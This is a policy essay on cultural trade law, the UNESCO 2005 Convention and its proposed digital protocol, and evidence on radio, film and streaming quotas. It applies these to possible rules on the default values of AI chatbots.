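Canada had given way much faster in January. Appleton (2026) recalls in *Not Yet* that Washington threatened a 100 percent tariff on all Canadian exports over an arrangement with China on electric vehicles and canola, and that Canada retreated within hours. He distinguishes the ability to refuse on a given night from the ability to hold a position for a decade, and Canada has so far shown only the first.

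### What this means for rules on American AI systems

CUSMA's cultural exemption probably would not cover a rule on chatbots' value defaults. Global Affairs Canada's *Cultural industries summary* describes cultural industries as those that broadcast or that publish, distribute or sell books, magazines, film, video and music. A company whose chatbot advises people about their aging parents does none of these things. The agreement's ordinary chapters would apply, including one on digital trade that forbids discriminating against digital products from another member.

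This may be less of a loss than it seems. Article 32.1 applies the GATS exception for public morals to the chapters on services and digital trade. If Canada could prove that a test on serious moral questions was necessary to protect public morals, the test would be lawful and the United States would gain no treaty right to retaliate. A rule that treated American and Canadian systems alike might need no exception at all. The right to an equivalent response applies only to measures that rely on the cultural exemption, so defending an AI rule as cultural could expose Canada to retaliation it would otherwise avoid.

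But neither argument would have stopped the August duties. A government that wants to regulate American AI systems has to ask what else it sells to the United States and how long it could do without those sales. It should also expect the companies to have leverage. Stephens recalls that when Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked most Canadian news on Facebook and Instagram, while Google agreed to pay $100 million a year. An AI developer could likewise withdraw its chatbot or delay new versions, and users would probably blame the government.

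The Canadian pattern offers these governments only limited encouragement. A rule on value defaults is more like a prominence rule than a levy because it concerns what people see, not who pays, and Canada refused to trade away that kind of control. But Canada's refusal was backed by concern for French, a language with millions of speakers and a provincial government ready to fight for it. Few voters anywhere have strong feelings about a chatbot's default answers, so a minister under tariff pressure might find such a rule the easiest concession to make.

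One case can't show how common either outcome would be. Canada depends unusually heavily on one market, the Trump administration has been unusually willing to disregard its own trade agreements, and disputes over cars and steel were under way at the same time. A country with more diverse trade might keep both its levy and its prominence rules, while a poorer one might lose both without anyone reporting what its negotiators said.

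## The UNESCO Convention of 2005 and its planned digital protocol

Canada and France pressed for a treaty that would give cultural policy a legal basis outside trade law. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Convention on October 20, 2005, by 148 votes to 2, with four abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it. UNESCO's members are now considering an additional protocol, a supplementary treaty on digital services that would bind only the states that ratify it.

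In a draft resolution from July 2026, *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à encourager l’élaboration d’un protocole additionnel*, the French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly (2026) writes that China, Brazil, India and many African and Latin American states supported the French and Canadian campaign during the original negotiations. In her account, the United States accepted the principle of cultural diversity but resisted putting it into practice quickly. American diplomats were blunter at the time, warning that governments could use the treaty to block imports and control information.

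By February 2026 the Convention had 160 member states plus the European Union, according to IFCCD (2026), the federation of creators' coalitions. China is a party. The United States never joined the Convention, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Other states can still use the treaty, because each party regulates the services sold on its own territory, whatever their origin. But the United States, home to the most widely used AI systems, has no duty to respect the treaty when it objects to such regulation.

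### What states must do and what they may do

The force of each article in the Convention depends on whether it uses "may", "shall endeavour" or "shall". Suppose Senegal's government worries that foreign films and AI systems poorly serve speakers of Wolof, the country's most widely spoken language.

In Article 5 of the Convention, the parties reaffirm their sovereign right to adopt cultural policies, provided these are consistent with the Convention. Article 6 lists measures that each party "may" adopt, including regulation, opportunities for domestic works, language rules, public money, support for artists and public broadcasting. Senegal could therefore subsidize Wolof novelists, require a streaming service to carry Wolof films, or do nothing. Governments could already do all this before 2005, so these articles are mainly useful for answering anyone who calls such policies illegitimate.

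Under Article 7, which covers promotion, parties "shall endeavour" to create conditions in which people can make and enjoy their own cultural expressions. A state that tries and fails has complied, and it would be hard to prove that a state had not tried. The article also calls for access to expressions from other countries, so it would not help a government that wanted to keep out foreign works.

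Article 16 is firmer. Developed countries "shall facilitate" cultural exchanges by giving preferential treatment to artists, cultural goods and cultural services from developing countries. For example, France might offer Senegalese musicians easier visas without asking for the same in return. In its comments on UNESCO's draft guidelines, IFCCD describes preferential treatment as the most binding article in the Convention. But the article sets no minimum, so one modest visa program might satisfy it. The article could help a Senegalese game studio sell in Europe, but it gives Senegal no right to influence how an American chatbot answers.

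Article 18 created the International Fund for Cultural Diversity, which relies mainly on voluntary contributions. States need only "endeavour" to contribute regularly. The fund has supported 164 projects in 76 countries since 2010, including 71 in Africa, according to UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026). UNESCO has generally capped grants at $100,000, so the total would be no more than about $16 million over 16 years, far less than the cost of training one leading AI model.

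Article 20 addresses how the Convention relates to other treaties, but its two paragraphs are in tension. The first says that parties do not subordinate the Convention to any other treaty, and that they must take it into account when they interpret their other treaties or sign new ones. The second says that nothing in the Convention modifies their rights and obligations under other treaties. If Senegal has promised at the WTO to open its market for computer services, that promise still binds it. The Convention can influence how Senegal interprets a vague term in the promise, or what it agrees to next time, but it cannot oblige the United States to accept Senegal's interpretation.

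Article 25 requires parties in a dispute to negotiate first, and they can agree to bring in a mediator. If that fails, either state can ask for a conciliation commission, unless the other opted out of conciliation when it joined. Both must consider the commission's proposal "in good faith", but they may reject it. No court can order a state to comply, and the treaty provides no penalty. A state that wins a WTO case, by contrast, can obtain permission to retaliate.

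The Convention therefore gives its parties broad freedom to act but requires very little of them. One of its few specific obligations is that they report to UNESCO every four years.

### Two decades of results

UNESCO based its 2026 assessment on those reports. It received 133 for the years 2021 to 2024, describing 3,908 policies and measures, and has identified more than 8,100 measures in all. The measures range from broadcasting quotas to artist residencies. Every reporting country now has a ministry or agency for culture, and 81 percent have an institution that collects cultural statistics.

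These figures show a lot of activity, but they don't show that the Convention caused it. States had film quotas in the 1920s and Europe had television quotas in 1989, and a government can report an old policy as easily as a new one. Measuring the treaty's effect would require comparing similar countries before and after they joined.

The results are weaker where the treaty asks states to help other countries. UNESCO found that 96 percent of developed countries help their own artists work abroad, but only 38 percent make it easier for artists from developing countries to come in. In June 2025, IFCCD called Article 16 under-implemented. In February 2026, Vietnam was still pressing UNESCO to make preferential treatment a priority, according to the People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam calls on UNESCO to prioritize preferential treatment for developing countries*.

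Trade agreements also rarely mention the Convention. Of 269 concluded since 2005, only 3 percent, or about eight, do so. The figure probably understates the Convention's influence, since an agreement can exempt film and television without naming it. Even so, the number is low given that Article 20 asks parties to take the Convention into account whenever they enter into new obligations.

Mira Burri, the trade lawyer who also criticized the cultural exception, has long faulted the Convention for giving states broad rights and few enforceable duties. UNESCO's figures mostly support her. UNESCO lists her among the report's external reviewers, so it at least showed its assessment to a critic.

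Supporters can answer that the Convention was mainly meant to protect states' freedom to act, and that states have plainly acted. That answer is fair for countries whose trading partners are also parties. But the Convention did not protect Canada from American pressure over streaming, because the United States had never accepted it.

The treaty has not changed the distribution of cultural trade much either. World trade in cultural goods reached $254 billion in 2023, and richer countries still dominate it. Culture receives 0.15 percent of development aid. UNESCO also counted 148 AI laws worldwide and found only one with culture at its core, though some of the others may deal with culture in passing.

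### The road to a protocol

The Convention's members first dealt with digital services in the 2017 guidelines, which offer advice on how to apply the treaty. A committee of 24 states prepares such guidelines, and the Conference of Parties, which includes all members, approves them. The 2017 guidelines created no new duties and were written five years before ChatGPT was released.

In December 2024 a group of 18 experts chosen by UNESCO's secretariat recommended a protocol to "complement, strengthen and enrich" the treaty in the digital environment, especially because of AI. According to IFCCD, the committee did not immediately endorse the idea. In February 2025 the committee asked for a comparison of the legal options, although one scenario would have allowed states to adopt a protocol by 2027.

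The Conference of Parties considered seven options in June 2025, which IFCCD's *Analytical Elements Related to a Survey on Legal Options* (2025) sets out.

| Option | Binding? |
| --- | --- |
| Revise the 2017 guidelines | No |
| Issue a general declaration | No |
| Adopt an action plan | No |
| Have UNESCO's General Conference adopt a recommendation | No |
| Amend the Convention | Yes |
| Adopt a declaration interpreting the Convention | Yes |
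| Add a protocol | Yes |

An amendment would reopen a text that 160 states have already accepted, and some of them might use it to weaken the text. An interpretive declaration could confirm that an existing article covers AI but could hardly create a new duty for developers. A protocol can add duties while leaving reluctant states free to stay out, which probably explains its appeal. But the states most willing to join may be the ones that already have strong cultural policies.

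The Conference chose to revise the guidelines first and study a protocol in the meantime. It was due to consider that study in spring 2027, and a protocol could have followed in 2029.

Support grew faster than this schedule allowed for. In February 2026 the committee agreed to recommend that the Conference adopt a protocol. CDCE (2026), a coalition of Canadian creators' organizations, described the support as nearly unanimous, and Laforce (2026), speaking for the IFCCD, welcomed a "near-consensus". Both organizations had campaigned for the protocol, but Szczepanski (2026), in the trade publication *AI*, similarly reported that a large majority of the parties favored developing one.

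The committee's decision covered only the form of the new instrument, not a finished text. In July, Morin-Desailly was still asking the French government to help start negotiations. Governments can easily endorse a protocol before its obligations are written down, so the near-consensus may break down during drafting.

The revision of the guidelines is also behind schedule. The IFCCD expected work to resume in the fall of 2026, and the International Publishers Association (IPA) does not expect the new guidelines to take effect until 2027. By early December, UNESCO had apparently not announced an agreed version.

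The leaders of French-speaking countries met in Phnom Penh in mid-November. Their declaration, OIF's *Appel de Phnom Penh* (2026), warns that digital technology could make cultures and languages more uniform. It cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics but does not mention the protocol, which the leaders might have been expected to promote. The omission does not necessarily mean that support has weakened, since most of the declaration is about protecting monuments, traditions and other heritage.

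The committee and the Conference are due to meet in 2027. If the Conference agrees to a protocol, states will still have to negotiate, adopt and ratify it. The Convention took 17 months to enter into force after its adoption. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2029 would bind its first members in 2031. It is unclear whether the committee's decision will bring the 2029 date forward.

### What the drafts are about

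The main demands of creators' organizations are authorization, remuneration and transparency. An AI developer would have to ask a Senegalese novelist, for example, before training a model on her book, pay her if she agrees, and disclose which books it used. Under the draft guidelines, states would confirm that an AI system's use of a copyrighted work requires the creator's permission, and would encourage creators and AI companies to negotiate licenses. The IFCCD wants states to go further and prohibit the copyright exceptions that let developers mine text and data for training.

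Money explains much of this emphasis. The IFCCD cites a forecast by the authors' confederation CISAC that AI will put 24 percent of music creators' income and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC has an interest in a high figure, and it published the forecast in November 2024, before most of today's systems existed. But the creators who would lose this income are organized and attend UNESCO's meetings, while users who get family advice that reflects slightly foreign values have no comparable representation.

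The other main subject of the draft guidelines is visibility. States would make national and local works easier to find, both on platforms with recommendation algorithms and on "conversational tools". A user who asked a chatbot for a novel set in Dakar should then hear about Senegalese authors. Extending prominence rules to chatbots would be a real step, but the rules would apply to the works a chatbot recommends and not to its other advice, such as whether a user's aging father should move in.

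Morin-Desailly's outline for the protocol has the same focus. She proposes five themes:

- transparency about the algorithms that influence access to cultural content
- access to local, national and culturally diverse works
- fair pay for creators and rights holders
- support for independent production by humans
- the full application of cultural policy online

None of them deals with the values in an AI system's answers. In the draft guidelines, a phrase about transparency on "value-sharing criteria" refers to how companies divide revenue, not to values of this kind.

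A few clauses in the draft guidelines could indirectly affect the default values of AI systems. States would support language models in many languages and encourage researchers, companies and linguistic groups to develop models adapted to those groups' cultures. They would also encourage developers to include works from developing countries in their training data. A model adapted to the culture of Wolof speakers, for example, might well advise a family differently. But states would only have to encourage this work, and no one would have to check whether it had changed the models' answers.

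The creators' organizations object to these clauses. The IFCCD would keep the cooperation with linguistic groups but delete the aim of building models adapted to their cultures. It opposes the clause on training data from developing countries because it thinks the clause implies a copyright exception. The *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* adds that supplying good data to lightly regulated companies is not the way to deal with homogenization.

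They are partly right, because more local text may add to a model's knowledge of a culture without changing its advice. The copyright objection is weaker, because a developer could pay for a license to include Senegalese novels.

The drafts also do not resolve a conflict between writers and speakers of the same language. A Wolof novelist has good reason to keep her book out of a training set until someone pays her, while someone who speaks only Wolof would benefit from a model trained on as much Wolof writing as possible. If licensing is slow or expensive, small languages will probably suffer most, because developers earn little from serving them. The IFCCD's demand for the free, prior and informed consent of linguistic communities would give those communities more control but could also delay licensing further.

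The IFCCD also argues that, to win broad support, the protocol should extend the Convention only to AI, the discoverability of cultural content, linguistic diversity and platform transparency, without intruding on the work of other organizations. This is a sensible way to get a treaty adopted, but it makes a clause on everyday advice unlikely, especially since Article 4 probably does not treat such advice as cultural expression.

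### The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an older, non-binding text, comes closer to the problem. UNESCO's members adopted it unanimously in November 2021, while the United States was outside the organization. Paragraphs 94 to 100, on culture, encourage states to preserve heritage with AI, train artists to use it, prevent a few companies from dominating cultural markets, make local content easier to find, study the effects on intellectual property, and help museums and libraries open up their collections.

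Paragraph 95 is the most relevant to value defaults. It encourages states to examine how language technology, such as automatic translation and voice assistants, affects the nuances of human expression, and to address harms such as the loss of dialects and endangered languages. The writing experiments with Indian and Japanese participants studied this kind of effect on expression. But the paragraph is about language and style, and only a generous reading would extend it to moral advice.

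The IFCCD finds the Recommendation too general, noting that the text mentions the diversity of cultural expressions only in passing and promotes AI as much as it warns against it. This is a reasonable complaint for creators who want to be paid, but the general wording is an advantage when dealing with value defaults because it draws attention to how AI affects everyone who uses a language, not only those who earn a living from it.

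States have no legal duty to follow the Recommendation, but they do report periodically on what they have done, and the IFCCD suggests these reports could cover AI's effects on the diversity of cultural expressions. UNESCO could also ask for measurements of how the main AI systems answer moral and social questions in each country's languages. That would need no new treaty and could begin years before a protocol entered into force.

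Other international texts offer little more. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is the first binding treaty on AI. According to the IFCCD, it does not mention cultural rights explicitly, though its general duty to respect human rights should include them. It also requires transparency suited to the risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content, but users cannot learn an answer's leaning from a label that identifies it as AI-generated.

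### What a clause on value defaults would have to contain

States could still cover default values in the protocol. The central sentence might read: "Each Party shall require providers of widely used AI systems to publish, in the principal languages of its territory, which way their default answers lean on a common set of moral and social questions." It would need several supporting provisions to work.

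1. *Scope.* The clause would have to apply to AI systems' answers whether or not they count as cultural expressions. Otherwise a developer could escape it by pointing to Article 4 of the Convention. It should also set a threshold, such as a number of users, so that it did not burden small developers.

2. *Definition.* The clause would have to define a value default as an average over many wordings in a stated language, so that no one could prove a violation with a screenshot of one bad answer.

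3. *Testing.* Developers would publish their results with a margin of error, together with the written rules they use in post-training. Independent researchers would need enough access to repeat the tests, and developers would have to test again after major updates.

4. *A limit on governments.* No party could use the clause to dictate an answer on a moral, religious or political question. Without this limit, a duty to disclose could easily become a way to impose official values.

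5. *Equal treatment.* The same duty would apply to domestic and foreign systems. This is fairer to developers and would also make the rule easier to defend under trade law.

6. *Money.* Wealthier parties would pay for tests in languages that developers neglect. The existing fund could not do this without much larger and more reliable contributions.

7. *Enforcement.* Each party would set penalties for developers that did not publish. Parties would report the results to UNESCO, preferably every year, since a four-year cycle would miss several generations of models. They would also accept conciliation without the right to opt out.

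The choice of questions would be the hardest part to negotiate. Questions about divorce and homosexuality would make one set of countries look poorly represented, while questions about corruption and the treatment of the elderly might do the same to others. Some governments would also try to exclude questions about political rights. States could leave the choice to an independent panel, but they would then argue over its membership.

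Publishing results would be a weak remedy if most users ignored them, but it would still give researchers regular, comparable measurements of the same systems in many languages, which they now lack. If those measurements showed that defaults were moving people away from values they wished to keep, states would have grounds for stronger requirements. Current evidence does not show this, so a duty to make chatbots favor local values would be premature.

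A government could require the same disclosures under its own law, but a treaty could set a common test. If every country wrote its own questionnaire, developers would duplicate much of their work and nobody could compare the results. However, a technical standard could also provide a common test, and experts could revise it as the systems changed without waiting for states to ratify anything.

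## Quotas and prominence rules, and what an AI version would count

A quota specifies what to count, which items qualify as domestic (the origin test), and how many of them there must be (the threshold). French radio stations, for example, count minutes of music, treat songs mostly in French as domestic, and must give those songs at least 35 percent of that time. A state that wants a quota for AI systems has to define all three.

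A prominence rule also needs an origin test, because a service has to identify which works to promote. But the rule regulates where the service shows those works, not how many it carries.

### Four media quotas

| Rule | What counts | Origin test | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French radio | Minutes of music from 6:30 a.m. to 10:30 p.m. (from 8 a.m. on weekends) | The song is mostly in French | 35 to 60 percent, depending on the station |
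| Korean cinema | Days a year on which a cinema shows Korean films | The film is Korean | 146 days until July 2006, then 73 |
| Canadian television | Time in the schedule | The producer is Canadian and Canadians hold enough key creative jobs | Varies by broadcaster |
| EU on-demand services | Titles in the catalog | The work is European | 30 percent |

In France the threshold depends on the station's format. *Strategic responses to cultural quotas* (Kyle and Niu, 2017) lists 13 stations that had to reach 35 percent, 14 that had to reach 40 percent and three with higher quotas. Stations with younger listeners generally have lower quotas. Nearly all stations also have to give 20 or 25 percent of their music time to new songs and new artists.

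Korea's government cut its quota from 146 days a year (40 percent) to 73 days (20 percent) because of trade negotiations with the United States.

Canada has the most elaborate origin test for film and television. In its long-standing form, the producer must be Canadian and the production must earn at least six of ten points by filling key creative jobs with Canadians. The director and screenwriter are worth two points each, and the two lead actors, production designer, cinematographer, composer and editor are worth one each. The economist Perona notes that Canada's quotas depend on who produced the content and are separate from its language policy.

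In the EU, the measured share of EU works in catalogs depends heavily on what counts as one title. Grece (2025), in *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues*, follows the European Commission's guidelines and counts each season of a series as one title. In June 2025, EU works made up 24 percent of the films in catalogs but 15 percent of the television seasons. Counting every episode would give television more weight and lower the overall EU share.

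Whether catalogs pass the 30 percent mark also depends on the definition of "European." Works from EU countries averaged 22 percent of catalogs, and works from other European countries, mainly Britain, added 10 percent. On average, catalogs pass the mark only because British works count as European. A service in a small country can also comply with very few local works. In Latvia, 14 percent of the titles came from the EU, and only about 1 percent of those were Latvian.

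### Why origin tests ignore content

Under the Canadian test, a thriller set in Chicago passes if its producer, writer, director and both lead actors are Canadian, but a faithful adaptation of a Canadian novel about prairie farmers fails if its producer is American.

The French radio test is based on language instead of nationality, and its results are equally odd. Kyle and Niu reproduce an hour of the station Skyrock's playlist from March 2015. The playlist classes "Lean On", a hit by the American group Major Lazer and the French producer DJ Snake, as English, so the song did not count toward the quota. A rap in French did count, although it is named "Fresh Prince" after the American sitcom.

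Governments have good reasons to accept such oddities. An official can check a director's citizenship or a song's language in minutes, and two officials will usually agree. If officials had to decide whether a film was Canadian in spirit, they would be judging its ideas, and filmmakers would soon learn which ideas officials preferred. China's government introduced film quotas partly to preserve Chinese values, according to *The impact of protectionism on cultural industries* (Parc, Messerlin and Kim, 2022). Even those quotas restrict films for being foreign, and censors judge the content separately.

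But a country can meet its quota without preserving anything distinctive. Richardson and Wilkie, in *Faddists, Enthusiasts and Canadian Divas*, show how this could happen in a model of the music market. A quota leaves less airtime for foreign songs, but many listeners still want that sound, so new local bands supply it and domestic music becomes more international. A mild quota can still leave people better off in the model, because success becomes more profitable and more bands enter the market.

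### What French stations did

Bernier observes in *Local Content Requirements for Film, Radio, and Television* that economists mostly view quotas negatively, while law and practice tolerate them in those three media. Radio offers some of the best evidence on what quotas do, because monitoring companies log every song. Kyle and Niu used logs of 11.5 million plays on 34 large French stations from January 2013 to April 2016, along with the average audience for each quarter-hour.

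The quota clearly changed what stations played. Fun Radio played very little French music outside quota hours and a steady, much higher share during them. Across all stations, French songs got about 1.4 minutes more per quarter-hour when the quota applied, compared with an overall average of 3.1 minutes. English songs lost about as much time as French songs gained, according to a related estimate. Day and night audiences differ in other ways, so the quota may not explain the whole difference, but the Fun Radio pattern is hard to explain without it.

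Stations also moved French songs to times when fewer people were listening. With each 2.7-fold increase in audience (one unit on the logarithmic scale Kyle and Niu use), French songs lost about 9 percent of their average airtime and English songs about 3 percent. Both lost airtime because stations carry more talk and advertising at peak hours.

French songs might have driven listeners away, which would produce the same pattern. Kyle and Niu therefore used only the changes in audience that the hour, day and month predict, since people drive to work whatever is on the radio. This method deals with most but not all of the problem, because commuters may like different music from evening listeners.

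French songs reached fewer people each week on private stations than they would have if every quarter-hour had exactly met the quota, and more on public stations, which depend less on advertising. Stations that gained listeners over the period shifted French songs away from busy hours somewhat more than stations that lost listeners, but this does not prove that shifting the songs attracted listeners.

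Most stations fell short of their French-language quota, but the regulator recorded only seven to ten violations a year and punished them mildly. Some stations complained that the 40 percent quota was too hard to meet, and critics worried that stations were repeating a small number of French songs to meet it. In March 2016 the quota for some stations fell to 35 percent.

### Korean films under two kinds of quota

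Before it relied on the screen quota, Korea used an import quota, which from 1966 set a ratio of three Korean films for every foreign one. *The effects of protection in cultural industries* (Parc, 2016) finds that the industry complied. Foreign films were about 25 percent of those shown but sold 62 percent of the tickets on average between 1965 and 1986. In 1975, the average foreign film sold 13 times as many tickets as the average Korean one.

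Korean companies made cheap films to earn the right to import foreign hits, much as American companies had done in Britain between the wars. The government had hoped that good films would earn foreign currency for further production, but exports fell from almost 80 films a year in the 1970s to 17 a year in the early 1980s.

After the import quota ended in 1986, the 146-day screen quota became the main protection for Korean films. Parc argues that it made no notable difference, because it required cinemas to show Korean films but could not make people watch them. It may have made the competition stronger, since importers with fewer days to fill chose only the foreign films most likely to succeed. He attributes the industry's later success to business reforms. Hollywood studios gained the right to distribute their films directly, and large Korean companies learned from them how to finance,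 produce and market films as a single operation.

After Korea halved its quota in 2006, admissions to Korean films fell sharply from 2007 to 2009 and then recovered. Parc does not think the cut caused the fall, because Korean producers made about as many films as before and foreign films did not pick up the lost audience.

But Parc also reports that investment in Korean films dropped sharply from 2006 to 2007, and he suggests that investors were avoiding risk during radical changes such as the quota cut. If so, the cut may have hurt Korean films by lowering their budgets rather than their number. Parc also has no data on how many days cinemas showed Korean films. Some observers believe that nobody actively enforced the quota before 1993, in which case the weak years before then are poor evidence about the effects of an enforced quota.

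Korean films averaged 54 percent of the market in the decade before Parc's study, well above what either version of the quota required. Cinemas that earn more than half their money from Korean films would probably show them for at least 73 days even without a law. The quota might help if local films lost their popularity again, but it can't explain why they became so popular.

Studies comparing film quotas across countries have reached conflicting results. *In Search of an Effective Trade Policy for the Film Industry* examines nine countries over forty years and concludes that quotas don't protect domestic film and that governments should avoid them "at all costs". Kyle and Niu cite a study by Ren of films from 78 countries, which found that quotas and investment restrictions increased the diversity of local films. Countries often adopt quotas because their films are struggling, which makes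 it hard to tell the effect of a quota from its cause.

### Music charts and streaming catalogs

*Pop Internationalism* (Ferreira and Waldfogel, 2010) tested the fear that foreign music displaces domestic music, using pop charts since 1960 from 22 countries that make up more than 98 percent of the world music market. It found that listeners strongly favored domestic music, and that this preference had recently grown. The United States had a smaller share of the music trade, relative to the size of its economy, than many smaller countries. The researchers think radio quotas may explain part of the growth in domestic listening, but the charts alone cannot show how much.

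The finding weakens the idea that large exporters always crowd out local culture once communication becomes cheap. It may not carry over to AI, because a leading AI model has high fixed costs, as a Hollywood film does, whereas a band can record a hit for very little money.

A streaming catalog can differ widely from what people watch. Grece found that European works were 46 percent of the nearly 200,000 different titles available in the EU but only 32 percent of catalog entries, because the typical EU title appears in fewer catalogs than the typical American one. Their share of viewing time was lower still, at 25 percent, including 16 percent for EU works, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025). That figure covers Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and HBO Max in nine EU countries from January to September 2024. American works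 had 61 percent, according to informitv's *Fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025).

These percentages come from different samples, but the Observatory also compared catalogs and viewing directly. In seven of the nine countries, EU works had a smaller share of viewing than of the catalog. The Observatory's previous report had put European works at 30 percent of viewing time, so the rule has not brought steady growth. Without figures for similar countries that had no quota, nobody can tell whether viewing would have been even lower without the rule.

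Viewing is also concentrated, with less than 0.1 percent of works accounting for about 14 percent of viewing time. In a catalog of 10,000 titles, that would be fewer than ten. A service could therefore raise its European share by adding hundreds of cheap old films and hardly change what its customers watch. In November 2026, pressetext's *40 Prozent Originalinhalte bei Fernsehstaffeln* reported that viewing of EU works is much more concentrated than viewing of works from anywhere else.

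Viewers seek out works from their own country. National works accounted for 55 percent of viewing time for EU works, although they were a minority of the EU works on offer. A "European" quota counts many titles from neighboring countries that interest viewers less.

### How a quota can reduce variety

Richardson (2004), in *Cultural quotas in broadcasting I*, imagines two radio stations that each choose a mix of local and foreign music. Listeners want different mixes, and they dislike the advertising that earns the stations money. The stations gain from choosing different mixes, because each then has listeners who would not easily switch to the other.

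Suppose one station would choose to play 20 percent local music and the other 70 percent. A 40 percent quota forces the first station to double its local music, but the second can stay at 70. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30, and people who want 80 percent foreign music no longer have a station for it.

In Richardson's (2004) full model, where both stations can adjust their playlists and advertising, a quota still makes the stations more alike and lowers overall welfare. Listeners may gain because stations carry less advertising, but that gain is smaller than the other losses. An advertising cap and a publicly funded station without advertising also reduce variety in the model.

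Perona describes another way quotas can reduce variety. A station that has to drop some foreign hits replaces them with the local songs closest in style. Airtime is limited, so the station makes room by cutting less popular genres, such as jazz. Kyle and Niu also cite a study by Masood, who found that Brazil's cinema quota reduced the diversity of foreign films.

Richardson's model has only two stations and one kind of variety, while a French listener can choose among dozens of stations and streaming services. The model is best read as a warning that applying the same minimum to every supplier can increase the amount of local work while leaving people with fewer real alternatives.

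### Prominence rules in the EU, Canada and Quebec

Prominence rules are meant to close the gap between what a service offers and what people find. The EU's 2018 directive suggests that on-demand services meet their prominence duty with a special section on the home page, a way to search for European works, or a share of the banners that advertise titles. Viewing of European works still lags behind their share of catalogs, so the duty has not closed the gap, though it may have narrowed it.

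Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 focuses on results. Services must clearly promote and recommend Canadian programs in English, French and Indigenous languages. They must also ensure that "any means of control of the programming generates results allowing its discovery" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *The CRTC will go ahead with Cancon rules the U.S. opposes*). This seems to cover search boxes, menus and recommendation systems. A subscriber who searches for crime dramas, for example, should have a fair chance of finding a Canadian one. The Act doesn't let the regulator order a service to use a particular algorithm, so the service can decide how to produce that result.

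Quebec's Bill 109, which also came up in the trade dispute with Washington, goes further. It requires streaming services to register and offer an interface that users can easily switch to French. It also lets the government set rules on the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language content. The legislature adopted it in December 2025 with support from every party. As of August 2026 it was not in force, because the government still had to create an oversight office and decide which services to cover.

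The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.*, calls the law unconstitutional, unnecessary and unworkable. He argues that it is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and he expects the federal government to support a court challenge. He also objects on practical grounds that a required proportion is really a quota, and that services could meet it by offering fewer English-language programs.

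The arithmetic supports his objection. If a service has 1,000 titles, 100 of them in French, it can reach a required share of 20 percent by adding 125 French titles (225 out of 1,125) or by deleting 500 other titles (100 out of 500). Deleting titles is cheaper, but it gives French speakers nothing new to watch. Regulators could prevent this by setting a minimum number of French titles instead of a share. The objection does not apply to the parts of the law about promotion.

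### A share of the training text

The AI rule closest to a catalog quota would require that a percentage of the text a model learns from, set by the state, be local. Text would count as local if a local publisher had issued it or if it was in a national language.

National quotas for radio and cinema don't conflict, because each country has its own stations and screens. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If 60 countries each required 2 percent of the training text to be their own, the quotas would add up to 120 percent. Defining quotas by language would ease the problem, because the same Spanish text could count for many countries. But text from Spain could then fill most of Mexico's quota, much as the EU works in Latvian catalogs are hardly ever Latvian.

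Small languages also have little text to train on. Suppose a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens and a state requires 1 percent of them, or 200 billion, to be in its national language. If only 2 billion tokens of usable text exist in that language, the developer has to use all of it 100 times or fill the gap with machine translations. Like quota quickies, these translations would be made to meet the quota, and training on them might make the model worse in the language the state wanted to protect.

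A regulator would also struggle to check compliance, because the leading developers don't disclose their training data. It could demand confidential access, but even accurate figures would help it learn little about a model's default values, because developers can change those in post-training.

### A share of the answers

A state could instead regulate the answers themselves. For example, it could write 1,000 moral questions and require a chatbot to give the local answer to at least 30 percent of them. But an answer has no director, crew or place of production, so regulators could classify it as local only by judging its content, which media law was designed to avoid.

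The regulator therefore needs an answer key, so it surveys 1,000 citizens and treats the majority view on each question as the local answer. If the chatbot's answers already match the majority view on 600 of the 1,000 questions, such as whether it is wrong to cheat a friend, it scores 60 percent and complies without changing anything.

The regulator might then decide to count only distinctively local answers, meaning those that differ from the chatbot's original default. The chatbot's score would drop to zero, and to reach 300 it would have to adopt the majority view on three-quarters of the 400 questions where its default differs from that view. The same 30 percent quota could therefore require either no changes or changing most of the answers that differ from the majority view, depending on how the regulator defines "local".

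The developer would also choose which 100 answers to keep. It would probably start by changing the chatbot's advice on gifts, table manners and forms of address, and keep its views on divorce and aging parents. French stations did something similar when they moved French songs to quieter hours. The developer could instead shrink the total, as a streaming service can by deleting titles. If the chatbot changed 90 answers and refused to discuss 700 of the questions, 90 of its remaining 300 answers would be local, which is exactly 30 percent.

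The answer key is unreliable too. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it can't identify the majority view when opinion splits 52 to 48. If 50 of the 300 required answers concern questions this close, a chatbot could pass under one survey and fail under the next without having changed.

The state might try to avoid an all-or-nothing key by requiring the local answer 30 percent of the time on every question. Of ten people who asked whether their father should move in, about three would get the local answer and seven the default, and chance would decide who got which. A streaming quota leaves the choice to the viewer, who can see both French and American films in the catalog. A chatbot user sees one answer and doesn't know that another person got the opposite advice. Chance would also affect the test. If the regulator asked each question once,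 a chatbot that met the target exactly would usually score between 272 and 328, and would fail about half the time.

Compulsion is a more serious problem than measurement. A station that plays a French song does not endorse its lyrics, and a presenter can make fun of it afterward. A chatbot that tells a woman to take in her father because an official answer key requires it presents the state's opinion as advice. The developer has to publish this advice even if it believes the advice is wrong.

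American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In 1997 it upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, after finding that those rules did not depend on what the stations broadcast. Courts have not settled how far these cases apply to AI answers, and other countries allow more regulation of speech. But an answer quota would be hard to defend wherever courts ask whether the state is dictating opinions.

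### A share of the models on offer

A state could also require any app store, phone or cloud service that offers a menu of AI models to include some local ones. With a 30 percent quota, a menu of ten models would need three local ones. National quotas would not conflict, because each country could have its own menu. Developers would not have to change what their systems tell people.

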